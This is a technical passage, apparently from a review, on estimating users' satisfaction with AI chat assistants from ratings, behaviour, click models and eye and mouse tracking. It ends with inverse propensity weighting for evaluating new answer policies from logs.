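The quality of the user's prompt also matters. Liu and colleagues had prompts scored from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and creativity, and averaged the scores.

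| Prompts | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Followed by a complaint | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Followed by praise | 0.18 | 0.33 |

In LMSYS, both praise and complaints tended to follow poorer prompts. An assistant that receives more vague requests could therefore attract more complaints without being any worse. In WildChat, the average prompt scores hardly differ, but the prompts that led to praise scored 0.55 for creativity, against 0.24 for the random sample. Without creativity, their average would be 0.30, below the random sample's 0.33. Praise in WildChat may therefore partly reflect how many people were asking for stories and other creative work. Such confounding may help explain why Liu and colleagues got mixed results from training on users' reactions.

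### Feedback that applies to one person

Some accurate feedback reveals little about what other people want. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model classified 47.9% as applying to everyone, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of the 165 classifications checked. The researchers discarded the rest of the feedback, including cases like the vegan pasta, because they wanted to improve answers for all users. A developer who wants to adapt an assistant to one person would keep the feedback they discarded.

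Comparing a message with the same user's previous one can also help identify dissatisfaction. One method that Saito and colleagues tested looks for messages that are unusual compared with the others in the collection. It scored 20% with only the latest message and 33% when it also had the previous one. The dissatisfied messages that benefited from this comparison averaged 10 words, while those that stood out under every condition averaged 28. In one example, a user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and then replied "SHORTER". The user had marked the first bio as dissatisfying, which that word alone would not have shown.

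## How well behavior matches users' own ratings

To find out whether a reply like "SHORTER" usually means dissatisfaction, researchers need behavior records and ratings from the same people. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) uses both, from an Alexa assistant that guided people through recipes and do-it-yourself projects by voice and touchscreen. The dataset contains 30,000 conversations of at least three turns, collected over 12 months. The assistant asked for a rating from 1 to 5 at the end, and users gave one in just over 5,000 conversations (16.7%).

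The team measured 39 features of the rated conversations and compared each with the rating using Spearman's rank correlation. This method ranks the conversations by the feature and by the rating, then compares the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Feature | Rank correlation with rating |
|---|---|
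| Progress through the task | 0.26 |
| Starting a task; completing it | 0.24 each |
| Reaching the step-by-step instructions | 0.23 |
| More turns in the greeting stage | −0.16 |
| Longer user messages | −0.14 |
| More turns spent searching for a task | −0.08 |
| Slower replies from the user | −0.06 |

The strongest correlation between any feature and users' ratings was 0.26, for progress. If progress and ratings both followed bell curves, the conversation with more progress would have the higher rating in about 59% of pairs of conversations, compared with 50% by chance. Even the correlation of −0.06 for slow replies is statistically significant, but only because 5,000 conversations are enough to detect a very weak relationship.

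Mean ratings rose with progress, from 3.05 among users who never started a task to 3.84 among those who started and 4.17 among those who finished. The cause is unclear. Progress may please people, annoyed people may stop early, and some of those who never started may have been trying out the assistant with no plan to cook. Progress was easy to measure because this assistant led users through fixed stages, whereas an open conversation with ChatGPT usually has no final step.

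### Judging satisfaction from the transcript

Ferreira and colleagues also tested whether other people could recognize satisfaction from reading a conversation. Three annotators rated 100 conversations from the user's point of view, 20 for each user rating from 1 to 5. The annotators' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.70 with one another but only 0.24 with the users' ratings. By the same bell-curve conversion, two annotators would put a pair of conversations in the same order about 75% of the time, and an annotator and a user about 58% of the time.

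The team then counted ratings of 1 and 2 as negative and the rest as positive. The annotators agreed with one another in 80% of cases and with the users in 61%. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Annotators and users agreed 61% of the time. The published figures imply that they would agree about 50% of the time by chance, so κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.61 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.22. Agreement among the annotators was higher, with a κ of 0.59.

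The researchers attribute the mismatch to stricter annotators, who averaged 2.7 when users averaged 3.4. But 3.4 is the users' average for all rated conversations. The sample had 20 conversations at each rating, so the users' average for it must be 3.0, and the gap is only 0.3 points. Strictness would also have little effect on a rank correlation over the five-point scale, since taking a point off every score keeps the conversations in the same order. It seems more likely that the transcripts left out things that mattered to the users, such as whether a recipe worked.

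Annotators can agree almost perfectly with one another and still misjudge how satisfied the user was. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024), 51 people brought their own questions to a chat service over 45 days. Human agents searched the web and answered as if they were an AI system. The users graded 1,131 conversations and the individual answers in them from 0 to 4. Three annotators then graded a sample of the conversations. Their median grade matched the user's exactly 33% of the time, or 62% after the researchers merged the top two grades.

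The annotators then looked at one another's grades, discussed the cases on which they disagreed, and reconsidered them. Kappa among the annotators rose from −0.13 to 0.96, but their grades never exactly matched users' grades more than 38% of the time. In 33 conversations the annotators and the user were at least two grades apart, and in 29 of these the user was less satisfied. The most common complaint was that answers were too short (8 cases). Three users found them too long, and two said the agent was too slow, which is hard to notice when reading a finished conversation.

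Chu and colleagues also tested whether the decision to continue could help. Their model assumes that a user sends another message only if they still have patience and do not yet have what they need:

Pr(the user continues) = p × (1 − s),

where p is the probability that the user still has patience and s the probability that they are already satisfied. A user with p = 0.9 and s = 0.5 has a 45% chance of continuing, and so does one with p = 0.45 and s = 0. The decision alone therefore cannot separate a satisfied user from an impatient one, so the model also uses the grades, lengths and positions of the answers.

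The test was to pick which of two conversations by the same user had the higher rating, so guessing would score 50%. Taking the median of the annotators' grades for individual answers scored 64.6%, and the model with patience and satisfaction scored 70.1%. A simpler formula that took account of answer position and conversation length scored 69.6%, so most of the gain did not require a model of patience. Replacing the annotators' grades with the users' own raised the simpler formula to 88.3% and the patience model to 86.9%, a much larger gain than came from modeling the decision to continue.

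### Who gives ratings

Every user in Chu and colleagues' study had agreed to give grades. In ordinary products, only 1–3% of users leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to an estimate cited by Chang and colleagues. The Alexa assistant got a much higher rate by asking for a rating at the end of each conversation, but five out of six conversations still had none. The ratings clustered at 1 and 5, which Ferreira and colleagues take as a sign that people mostly rate after very good or very bad experiences.

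If so, the correlation of 0.26 is probably too high for users in general, because it is easier to tell delighted users from furious ones than to rank people with middling experiences. There is a standard correction for this. Let r be the correlation among people who rated, and u the variance of satisfaction among all users divided by its variance among those who rated. If the relationship is linear and only satisfaction affects who rates, then

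r(all users) = r√u / √(1 − r² + u r²).

If satisfaction varied twice as much among raters as among all users, u would be 0.5, and 0.26 would fall to about 0.19.

Selection can also hide a relationship between behavior and satisfaction. Someone who walks away in irritation may never hear the request for a rating, so the sample may lack some of the worst experiences. And selection can create a relationship where none exists. Suppose that half of 1,000 users finish their task and half are satisfied, with no connection between the two. Everyone who finishes gives a rating, but those who do not finish give one only if they are dissatisfied. The ratings would then come from 500 people who finished, half of them satisfied, and 250 who did not, all dissatisfied. The correlation between finishing and satisfaction would be 0.5 among raters and zero among all users.

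The clustering affects the 100 conversations the annotators read less, because the researchers chose equal numbers at each rating. That probably made the task harder, since the sample had a larger share of middling conversations than the full set. The researchers also included only conversations with less than 20% touch input, although touch accounted for 64.7% of turns overall. The 0.24 is therefore not an estimate for ordinary use of the assistant, and with 100 conversations its margin of error is roughly 0.2 either way.

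### Accuracy and the base rate

Other studies report accuracy, the share of cases that a signal classifies correctly. Accuracy is misleading when most users are satisfied. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and a developer counts everyone who does not swear at the assistant as satisfied. If nobody swears, the rule labels all 1,000 users satisfied and is right 80% of the time, even though it does not distinguish satisfied users from dissatisfied ones. Chance agreement is also 80%, so kappa is zero.

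The table compares this rule with two other invented signals, each of which flags some users as dissatisfied.

| Signal | Satisfied users flagged | Dissatisfied users flagged | Accuracy | Kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | 0 of 800 | 0 of 200 | 80% | 0 | Undefined |
| Rephrase | 200 of 800 | 140 of 200 | 74% | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Complaint | 4 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 82% | 0.14 | 0.25 |

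Rephrasing predicts dissatisfaction less accurately than the useless rule, but 41% of users who rephrase are dissatisfied, compared with 9% of those who do not. Complaining correlates with satisfaction only about as strongly as the best feature in the Alexa study, even though 83% of users who complain are dissatisfied. The correlation is low because 90% of dissatisfied users do not complain, and identifying them would require other evidence, such as mouse or eye movements.

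*Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (Choi, Ahmadvand and Agichtein, 2019) used 5,044 rated conversations with an Alexa chatbot that talked about films, music and other topics. Conversation length correlated only weakly with the rating (0.095). The paper's predictor, ConvSAT, used the words of the conversation and 51 behavioral measures, including pauses, repeated words and changes of topic, to predict whether each rating was above or below 3.5. It was right in 73.1% of 93 test conversations.

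ConvSAT classified about 68 of 93 conversations correctly, or about 73%. Always choosing the larger class would have been right for 55 of them, or 59%. This is a real improvement, though with 93 conversations ConvSAT's accuracy has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The paper's text and its table of ratings disagree about whether the larger class was satisfied or dissatisfied.

ConvSAT did better at judging satisfaction after each turn, with 79.3% accuracy, and removing the behavioral measures lowered its accuracy by about two points. But the correct answers in that test came from two annotators who had read the transcripts. Annotators matched users poorly in the other studies, so this result mainly shows that a program can learn to agree with annotators.

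Microsoft later used a language model to estimate user satisfaction from conversations with its Copilot assistant. In this method, called SPUR, the model first reads conversations with known ratings and extracts the remarks that revealed users' satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It then summarizes these remarks into two lists of ten common patterns, such as praising the answer or switching topics after a mistake. Finally, it scores new conversations against the lists, which gives developers a breakdown of the reasons for each score, according to *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (2024).

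Microsoft tested SPUR on conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It reported weighted F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each class, then averages those scores weighted by class size. SPUR scored 77.4, GPT-4 without SPUR's lists scored 74.1, and a method based on numerical representations of the text scored 57.0.

Whether SPUR's weighted F1 of 77.4 is good depends on the share of ratings that were thumbs-up. If 80% were, always guessing thumbs-up would have an F1 of 2 × 0.8 × 1/(0.8 + 1) = 0.889 on thumbs-up and zero on thumbs-down, for a weighted score of 71.1, only 6.3 points below SPUR. The same guess would score only 33.3 if the ratings were evenly split, which would make SPUR's lead large. The UXBench prediction test avoided this ambiguity by using equal numbers of well-received and badly received answers.

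Reward models scored 17.8 in Microsoft's test, where random guessing would score around 50. Microsoft attributes the low score to the models learning from people other than the user in the conversation. That is a problem, but a score so far below chance may also result from a badly chosen cutoff between good and bad answers.

### Ratings as a standard of truth

All these comparisons treat the rating as correct. A rating is fairly direct evidence of satisfaction but weaker evidence of quality. For example, a user who follows bad instructions for fixing a tap may give them five stars before the leak comes back.

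Ratings can also be unreliable evidence of satisfaction. Choi and colleagues examined 20 written comments at each rating level. One annotator judged that 80% of the comments with three stars came from dissatisfied users, as did 40% of those with four stars and 15% of those with five. Fewer than 1% of raters left comments, and those who did may have been unusually keen to complain, but some people evidently give high ratings to conversations they disliked.

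Expectations also affect ratings. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each use one of six language models for three tasks. Before starting, participants read a web page that described their model either accurately or as better or worse than it was. Those told it was better initially rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those told it was worse. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work depended on the model's true capability, not the description.

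Changes in people's opinions during the session were more closely associated with how far the model had met expectations than with the quality of the work. On two different scales, an increase of one standard deviation in how far the model had met expectations went with changes in opinion of 0.47 and 0.50 standard deviations. The same increase in the quality of the work went with changes of −0.01 and 0.11, neither distinguishable from zero.

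This is good evidence that ratings depend partly on expectations, but it does not prove that users cannot recognize quality. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. Such noise would hide some of the effect of quality. Users' answers about their expectations and about the model are also both opinions from the same person, so they would tend to move together.

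Expectations also changed behavior. When inventing humorous acronyms, people who expected a better model than the one they were using sent more messages, wrote shorter ones and waited less between them. Expectations are therefore a confounder that can make behavior and ratings agree even when the answers are equally good. If users of a heavily advertised model write short, rapid prompts and give different ratings, that doesn't show that short prompts indicate the quality of its answers.

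Ratings also depend on when a message appears in the conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a public chat system, reports that people often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but react to the concrete answer that follows. Users also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. A user who was grateful for an answer several turns earlier may therefore give the thumbs-up to "have a good night".

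People also differ in how generously they rate. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic judges with the ratings that 90 users had given to 6,474 answers about recipes, gifts, travel and learning. A judge based on SPUR had a rank correlation of 0.11 with the users' ratings, but this was not a full test of SPUR because the judge ran on a small language model and had to rate each answer before seeing the user's reply. A judge that also had the person's ratings from other kinds of task reached 0.37. Reusing the person's rating of a similar past answer reached 0.35, so much of the gain may come from knowing how that person uses the scale.

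### What a weak correlation rules out

A correlation of 0.26 is too weak for progress through a task to substitute for one user's rating of one conversation. Noise in the ratings probably doesn't explain the weakness. If people rated the same conversation twice and their two ratings had a correlation of 0.5, even a perfect measure of satisfaction would have a correlation of at most √0.5, or about 0.71, with a single rating. Correcting for this noise would raise 0.26 only to 0.37.

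A signal that correlates weakly with ratings can still be useful when it appears, as with complaints. The problem is often that its absence is hard to interpret, as with the uncopied answers in Wang and colleagues' simulation. Combining several weak signals, as ConvSAT did, can also help, although 39 features that all measure progress in slightly different ways would add little to one another.

When a user's behavior and rating disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is misleading. In Saito and colleagues' data, one user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and marked the resulting list of ten as dissatisfying, yet then asked for "5 more", which looks like interest. Another user corrected the assistant about which television program they meant, but had not marked its answer as dissatisfying. They may have been content to clarify, or may not have bothered to mark it.

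A signal can also match ratings without adding information beyond the assistant's answer. Saito and colleagues trained a small model to find dissatisfied users. Its average precision was 32.0% when given only the assistant's answer, 33.1% when given only the user's next message, and 33.0% when given both. These differences are well within the variation between test runs, so in this small dataset, adding the user's next message to the answer did not detectably improve the model's predictions.

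Weak signals are more useful for comparing models than for judging single conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* reports a small study in which predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation ranked versions of the system in much the same order as a model trained on people's preferences. With the invented complaint signal, if the share of dissatisfied users rose from 20% to 30%, the complaint rate would rise from 2.4% to about 3.4%. For two models with similar users and tasks, that difference would be twice its standard error after about 2,500 conversations per model. In 100 conversations with one person, the same change would add about one complaint.

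## Click models from web search and reading experiments in chat

A user who doesn't react to an answer may have disliked it, or may never have read it. Search engines have the same problem with clicks, because nobody clicks on a result they haven't noticed. Search researchers deal with this by estimating, for each result, the probability that the user looked at it and the probability that the user would click on it after looking.

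### Where searchers look

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) reports an eye-tracking study of Cornell students who used Google to answer ten questions. The study got usable recordings from 29 students in the first phase and 16 in the second. In the second phase, one group saw Google's usual order, while a program secretly swapped the top two results for another group and reversed the whole page of results for a third.

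Students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. To check whether this was because Google had put the better result first, judges ranked the results by how promising their summaries looked. Some students saw Google's usual order and others saw the top two results swapped. Across both groups, students who clicked on only one of the top two chose the better one in 34 of 36 cases when it came first, but in only 9 of 24 when it came second.

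Joachims and colleagues attribute this to students' trust in Google's ranking, but some of it may have happened because students never saw the better result. In the first phase, they had looked at the second result before only 57% of clicks on the first.

The other results on the page also affected clicks. Students who saw the reversed page clicked on results that the judges considered less relevant, with an average rank of 3.27, compared with 2.67 in the other two groups (1 is the most relevant). A click is therefore stronger evidence of how a result looked compared with its neighbors than of how good it was.

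This led to a rule that uses clicks only to compare results, counting a clicked result as better than any skipped result above it. If a user clicks on results 1, 3 and 5, the rule counts 3 as better than 2, and 5 as better than 2 and 4. It leaves out result 6, which the user may not have seen. Skipped results above a click are safer to compare because people mostly read from the top. Before clicking on the third result, students had looked at the second 83% of the time.

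In the first phase, the rule's comparisons agreed with the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The rule did about as well on reversed pages (83.0%), so it didn't depend on Google's ordering. Another rule, that a clicked result is better than an unclicked one just below it, scored 84.1% in the first phase but only 70.0% on reversed pages. That rule would have scored 62.4% if users had always clicked the first result without reading, because Google usually puts better results higher.

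*A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* (Chapelle and Zhang, 2009) points out a weakness of preferring clicked results to skipped ones above them. Every such comparison favors the lower result, so a search engine that learns only from them tends to reverse its own ranking.

### Three models of clicking

The position-based model estimates how appealing each result is, instead of only comparing pairs. It multiplies two probabilities:

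Pr(click) = Pr(the user examines that position) × attractiveness,

where attractiveness is the probability that a user who examines the result clicks on it. Suppose 20% of users click on result A in first place, and 12% click on result B in fourth place. If everyone examines first place and 40% examine fourth, A's attractiveness is 0.20 and B's is 0.12/0.40 = 0.30. B would therefore get more clicks than A if it were first. Dividing by the probability of examination in this way is a simple form of propensity weighting.

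B would also get a 12% click rate if 80% of users, rather than 40%, examined fourth place and its attractiveness were only 0.15. Chapelle and Zhang note that the model needs data on the same results in different positions. If B's click rate is 30% in first place and 12% in fourth, the difference must come from its position, and the ratio of the two rates gives the 40%.

The model also assumes that a result's position affects only whether people look at it. This would be false if people trusted the ranking, because they would then prefer the top result even after seeing the others. *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation* (2026) reports a similar problem in carousels (rows of items that users scroll sideways), where position still affects clicks on items that people have examined.

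A good result can also stop people from looking further. The cascade model assumes that users read from the top, click on the first result that seems relevant, and stop. If rᵢ is the probability that result i seems relevant, then

Pr(click on result 3) = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)r₃.

In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell and Taylor (2008) changed the order of results on a major search engine and compared four explanations for how position affects clicks. The cascade model best explained clicks near the top of the page.

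Chapelle and Zhang, of Yahoo, give an example from British searches for "myspace". Users clicked on www.myspace.com 97% of the time when it ranked first, but only 11% of the time when it ranked second, below uk.myspace.com. A model that used only position and the result's appeal predicted a rate of 21% in first place, because moving from first to second usually only halves the rate. Under the cascade model, the observed rates imply that about 89% of users had already clicked on the British site and stopped, leaving 11% to consider www.myspace.com (0.97 × 0.11 ≈ 0.11).

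But the cascade model allows only one click per search, and it treats every click as a success. Chapelle and Zhang's dynamic Bayesian model separates how attractive a result looks from whether it satisfies the user after the click. Let a be the probability that a user who examines a result clicks on it, s the probability that the page then satisfies them, and γ the probability that an unsatisfied user keeps looking. Then

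Pr(the result satisfies a user who examines it) = a × s

Pr(the user examines the next result) = γ(1 − as).

A page with a sensational title might have a = 0.6 and s = 0.2, and a page with a dull title a = 0.3 and s = 0.8. The first would get twice as many clicks but satisfy only 12% of the people who looked at its search result, compared with 24% for the second.

The model estimates satisfaction from what people do after a click. In the simplest version, where γ = 1, unsatisfied users never give up, so the last click in a search must have satisfied the user. If a page gets 100 clicks and 40 of them are the last in their search, s is about 0.4, before a small statistical adjustment. This would overestimate s for impatient users, who may leave unsatisfied. Chapelle and Zhang write that estimating γ for each user would be better, but they use one value for everyone.

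They fitted the model to the logs of a commercial search engine and compared its rankings with editors' judgments, using a measure on which a perfect ranking scores 1. The dynamic Bayesian model scored 0.748, the cascade model 0.730 and a model based on position 0.705. Ranking by attractiveness alone scored 0.744, so most of the improvement did not come from estimating satisfaction. Satisfaction mattered more when they included clicks elsewhere on the page, such as on the "next" button, with the full model scoring 0.765 and attractiveness alone 0.756.

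### Applying the models to chat

*CLAX* (2025) notes that most later click models extend the position-based or cascade model. Their parts have rough counterparts in chat.

| In search | In chat | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Examining a result | Reading an answer | A user may read only the first few lines |
| A ranked list | Successive regenerations | The user has to request each one and wait |
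| The top two results | Two answers side by side | The product may require a choice |
| A click | A copy or a follow-up message | Reading alone may be enough |
| Satisfaction after a click | Success in using the copied text | The text leaves the chat |

Regenerations fit the cascade model fairly well. Suppose each version of a cover letter has a 30% chance of being good enough to copy, and the user keeps regenerating until one is. Under the model, 30% of users copy the first version, 21% the second and 14.7% the third, even though the versions are equally good. A developer can correct for this more easily than a search engine can, because the log shows who requested each version. Dividing the number of users who copied a version by the number who saw it gives 30% for all three.

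The remaining difficulty is that people who request a third version may be harder to please than those who stop at the first. The rule about skipped results has the same bias here as in search. If users copy only the latest version, every comparison favors the later answer, and the reward model may learn to prefer whatever distinguishes later versions.

The satisfaction step also applies to some copying. If a user copies code and returns with an error message, the answer was attractive enough to copy but did not satisfy them. If they copy it and never return, the simple version of the dynamic Bayesian model would count the answer as a success. Chu and colleagues' model of patience and satisfaction, described earlier, has almost the same form.

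Most chat answers, however, appear alone. If a user reads one answer and leaves, there is no skipped alternative to compare it with. Chapelle and Zhang's model also rules out good abandonment, in which a user is satisfied without clicking, though they suggested allowing for it in future work. Good abandonment is probably common in chat.

Chat answers rarely repeat. Chapelle and Zhang left out queries with fewer than ten searches, but a chat answer typically has one reader. A developer can't measure that answer's appeal by showing it in different positions to many people, so a reward model has to predict its appeal from similar answers. The estimate for one user then depends heavily on what other users did.

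Each message can also change the request, as "shorter" did in the cover-letter example, whereas skipping a search result leaves the results below it unchanged. Search users do something partly similar when they reword a query several times while looking for the same information. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, found that comparisons between results from different queries in such a sequence were also reasonably accurate, but the student's question in their experiment stayed the same throughout. Comparisons between chat answers are similarly plausible after the user rephrases a request, but much less so after the user adds a requirement.

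### Models for AI answers

Clicks are scarce even when a search page shows an AI answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a source cited in Google's AI summary in only about 1% of visits to these summaries. Models of satisfaction therefore need other evidence, including reading time and later searches.

Wang and colleagues described the two possible meanings of a long visit to a web page in their work on AI summaries, and built a system to choose between them. A language model reads the query, the summary and the pages the user visited. It labels each action as a good sign, a bad sign or neutral, then predicts the user's rating from 1 to 5. The researchers tested the system on searches from a commercial search engine where users had rated the summary in a pop-up.

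The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.47 with users' ratings. A fixed rule based on reading time reached 0.28, and one based on clicks and rewording reached 0.18. In a separate test without task-specific training, the correlation was 0.40 with behavioral data included and 0.33 without it, so behavior added some information beyond the text.

The same paper compares its system with G-CoS, a 2026 model of satisfaction with ChatGPT-like systems. G-CoS treats the quality of the answer as a gain and the user's behavior as a cost. This makes sense when a user has to repeat a request, but a follow-up question can come from curiosity. On the commercial searches, G-CoS scores had a rank correlation of 0.33 with ratings, though its designers did not build it for search summaries.

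The equation for copying discussed earlier, from Wang and colleagues' work on reward models, is closer to a click model. It has the same form as the position-based model, with the disposition to act in place of examination. If y is the probability that a user likes an answer and t the probability that they are disposed to copy, then

Pr(the user liked it, given that they did not copy it) = y(1 − t)/(1 − yt).

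For an answer with y = 0.5, this gives 29% when t is 0.6, as it might be for a factual question, and 49% when t is 0.05, as in casual chat.

The two factors are again hard to separate. A copy rate of 5% could mean that half of users like the answer and a tenth of those copy it, or that a tenth like it and half of those copy it. In web search, moving a result changes how likely users are to examine it without changing the result itself, but in chat both y and t depend on the same message and answer. The paper proves that its training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, which can't be confirmed from copy logs alone. A developer could get better evidence by randomly making the copy button easier or harder to reach, since that should change t but not y. No one appears to have published a click model fitted to real copying in a chat assistant.

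### Mouse and eye movements

Reading an answer in chat corresponds to examining a result in click models, and Chang and colleagues tried to measure reading directly. Their dataset, IFLLM, covers 1,336 tasks by 59 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers chose a topic from a list, calibrated a webcam that estimated where they were looking, and asked at least three questions. The website showed either one answer or two side by side, and recorded gaze and mouse positions about ten times a second. Workers had to rate or compare the answers before asking the next question.

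Workers focused mostly on the early part of an answer. They soon reached the end of short answers and went back over them, but with longer answers they spent more time near the beginning and moved on slowly. They also read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one, so position affected reading even when both answers were visible.

Workers' mouse movements correlated closely with their eye movements on medium and long answers, because they had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll, but only weakly on short ones. Mouse data alone would therefore give an assistant a reasonable estimate of how far someone had read a long explanation, but little indication of whether they had read a two-line reply. Reading habits also varied widely, with some workers reading steadily to the end, some going back repeatedly, and some barely reading the answer.

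The team then tried to predict which of two answers a worker preferred, using 695 comparisons. Random guessing would be right about half the time. The main method was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

| Method and information used | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language model, text only | 55.5% |
| Language model, text and selected behavior | 59.0% |
| Random forest, all features | 60.7% |
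| Random forest, 50 selected features | 64.2% |
| The same without gaze | 62.7% |
| The same without the mouse | 60.9% |

The 64% accuracy in the main result, up from 55%, is probably too high. To select the 50 features, the researchers trained a random forest on all the comparisons and kept the features it relied on most. They then tested a new forest on parts of the same data, so the test answers had already influenced the choice of features. The forest with all features avoids this problem and scored 60.7%. Dropping useless features may also have legitimately improved accuracy, so accuracy on new comparisons could be between 60.7% and 64%.

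The increase from 55.5% to 60.7% is about twice its standard error, if we treat the two methods' errors as independent. This is moderate evidence that behavior helps, though some of the gain could come from using a random forest instead of a language model. The evidence that mouse data is more useful than gaze data is weaker, because removing mouse data led to only 12 fewer correct predictions than removing gaze data.

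The 27 most active workers did 80% of the tasks. If comparisons from one worker appeared in both the training and test data, the forest could have learned that person's habits and might do worse on workers it had not seen. Adding the identities of the five most active workers did not improve its predictions, which is some evidence against this.

The task may also have created part of the signal. Workers who knew they had to choose would go back to the answer they were leaning toward. The further a worker read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it. In ordinary use, people who have what they need can stop reading and leave, but these workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on the conversation.

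Results were much weaker when workers rated a single answer from 1 to 5, which is closer to ordinary chat. Text and behavior together explained only about 5% of the variation in ratings. Workers seldom changed their score within a session, and some may have been more generous than others. When they compared the latest answer with the previous one, they preferred the latest 70% of the time, so order mattered here as well.

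Chang and colleagues also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and had GPT-4.1-mini score their answers from 1 to 10. Training on preferences predicted from text raised the average score by 0.12 points. Preferences predicted from text and mouse movements raised it by 0.35, but adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, even though that version had 64% accuracy. The researchers suspect it had learned noise in the gaze data.

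Training on the workers' actual choices raised the score by only 0.11. The predictions from mouse data included a confidence level, so training could give more weight to clear cases, while the workers' choices all counted equally. The comparison therefore doesn't show that mouse data is a better measure of people's preferences than their own choices.

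## Estimating what would have happened from biased logs

Even if a developer could interpret every reaction correctly, the log would contain reactions only to the answers the assistant gave. If the assistant answered a question about Python with three paragraphs, nobody knows whether the user would have copied a two-line answer. To find out whether shorter answers would do better, the developer has to rely on other turns in which the assistant happened to answer briefly.

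Researchers call such data bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, because a gambler who pulls one lever doesn't learn what another would have paid. In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) point out that these logs are biased, because they overrepresent the answers the old policy favored, and incomplete, because they lack feedback on the alternatives. Off-policy evaluation uses an old policy's log to estimate how a new policy would have done.

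### Inverse propensity scoring

The standard method gives more weight to reactions to answers that the old policy rarely gave. Let x be a request, a an answer, and r the reaction (1 if the user copies the answer, 0 otherwise). The old policy gives answer a with probability π₀(a|x), which is the answer's propensity, and the new policy would give it with probability π(a|x). If m(x, a) is the average reaction to that answer, the new policy's average reaction to request x is

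Σₐ π(a|x) m(x, a).

The log can't supply this directly, because its answers came from the old policy. But multiplying and dividing each term by π₀(a|x) leaves the sum unchanged:

Σₐ π(a|x) m(x, a) = Σₐ π₀(a|x) × [π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] × m(x, a).

The right-hand side is an average over the old policy's answers, with each reaction multiplied by the weight w = π(a|x)/π₀(a|x). The log is a sample of exactly those answers, so the developer can estimate the new policy's value from n logged turns:

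V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ.

If the old policy gave a particular answer one time in five and the new policy would always give it, each logged case with that answer has a weight of 5. It represents five similar requests, four of which got a different answer.

The estimate is unbiased if the propensities are correct and the old policy had some chance of giving every answer the new one might give. Unbiased means that the estimate's average over many possible logs equals the true value. The choice of answer also must not depend on anything that affects the reaction but is left out of the propensities. For example, an assistant might give shorter answers to users who type impatiently. If the developer calculated the propensities from the task alone, the estimate would mix the effect of length with the effect of impatience.

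### Copy rates for short and long answers

This example uses 1,000 invented turns, half coding requests and half casual chat. The assistant gives short answers to 20% of coding requests and 80% of chat requests, and long answers to the rest. Each weight in the table is for a new policy that always gives answers of the length shown.

| Request and answer | Turns | Copy rate | Copies | Propensity | Weight | Weighted copies |
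|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, short | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.2 | 5 | 250 |
| Coding, long | 400 | 0.6 | 240 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 300 |
| Chat, short | 400 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Chat, long | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.2 | 5 | 100 |

The raw copy rates are

Short: (50 + 40)/(100 + 400) = 0.18

Long: (240 + 20)/(400 + 100) = 0.52.

For a policy that always answers briefly, long answers have a weight of zero, so only the short ones count. The reverse is true for a policy that always answers at length. Dividing the weighted copies by all 1,000 turns gives

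Always short: (250 + 50)/1,000 = 0.30

Always long: (300 + 100)/1,000 = 0.40.

These values are correct. If all 1,000 requests had received short answers, users would have copied 250 of the 500 coding answers and 50 of the 500 chat answers, for a total of 300. Users copy long answers more often, but by 10 percentage points rather than 34. The other 24 points come from the type of task, which is a confounder here too.

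The bias can also reverse the result. If the assistant had given short answers to 80% of coding requests and 20% of chat requests, the raw copy rates would be 0.42 for short answers and 0.28 for long ones, even though users copy long answers more often in both tasks.

In the earlier example of models A and B, the developer had to know each conversation's type. Weighting requires only that the system save the propensity with each answer, because that number already accounts for any effect of the task on the choice of length.

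Weighting makes the estimate noisier. With 1,000 turns, the standard error of the weighted gap is about 4.7 points, compared with 2.8 for the raw gap. With 97 turns, the average for a Cider Chat user, the weighted gap's standard error would be about 15 points, too large to detect a 10-point preference in one person.

### Ways to reduce the noise

Noise becomes a serious problem when propensities are small. If the old policy had a 0.1% chance of giving an answer that the new policy would always give, that answer would have a weight of 1,000. A single copy of it among 1,000 turns would then add 100 percentage points to the estimated copy rate.

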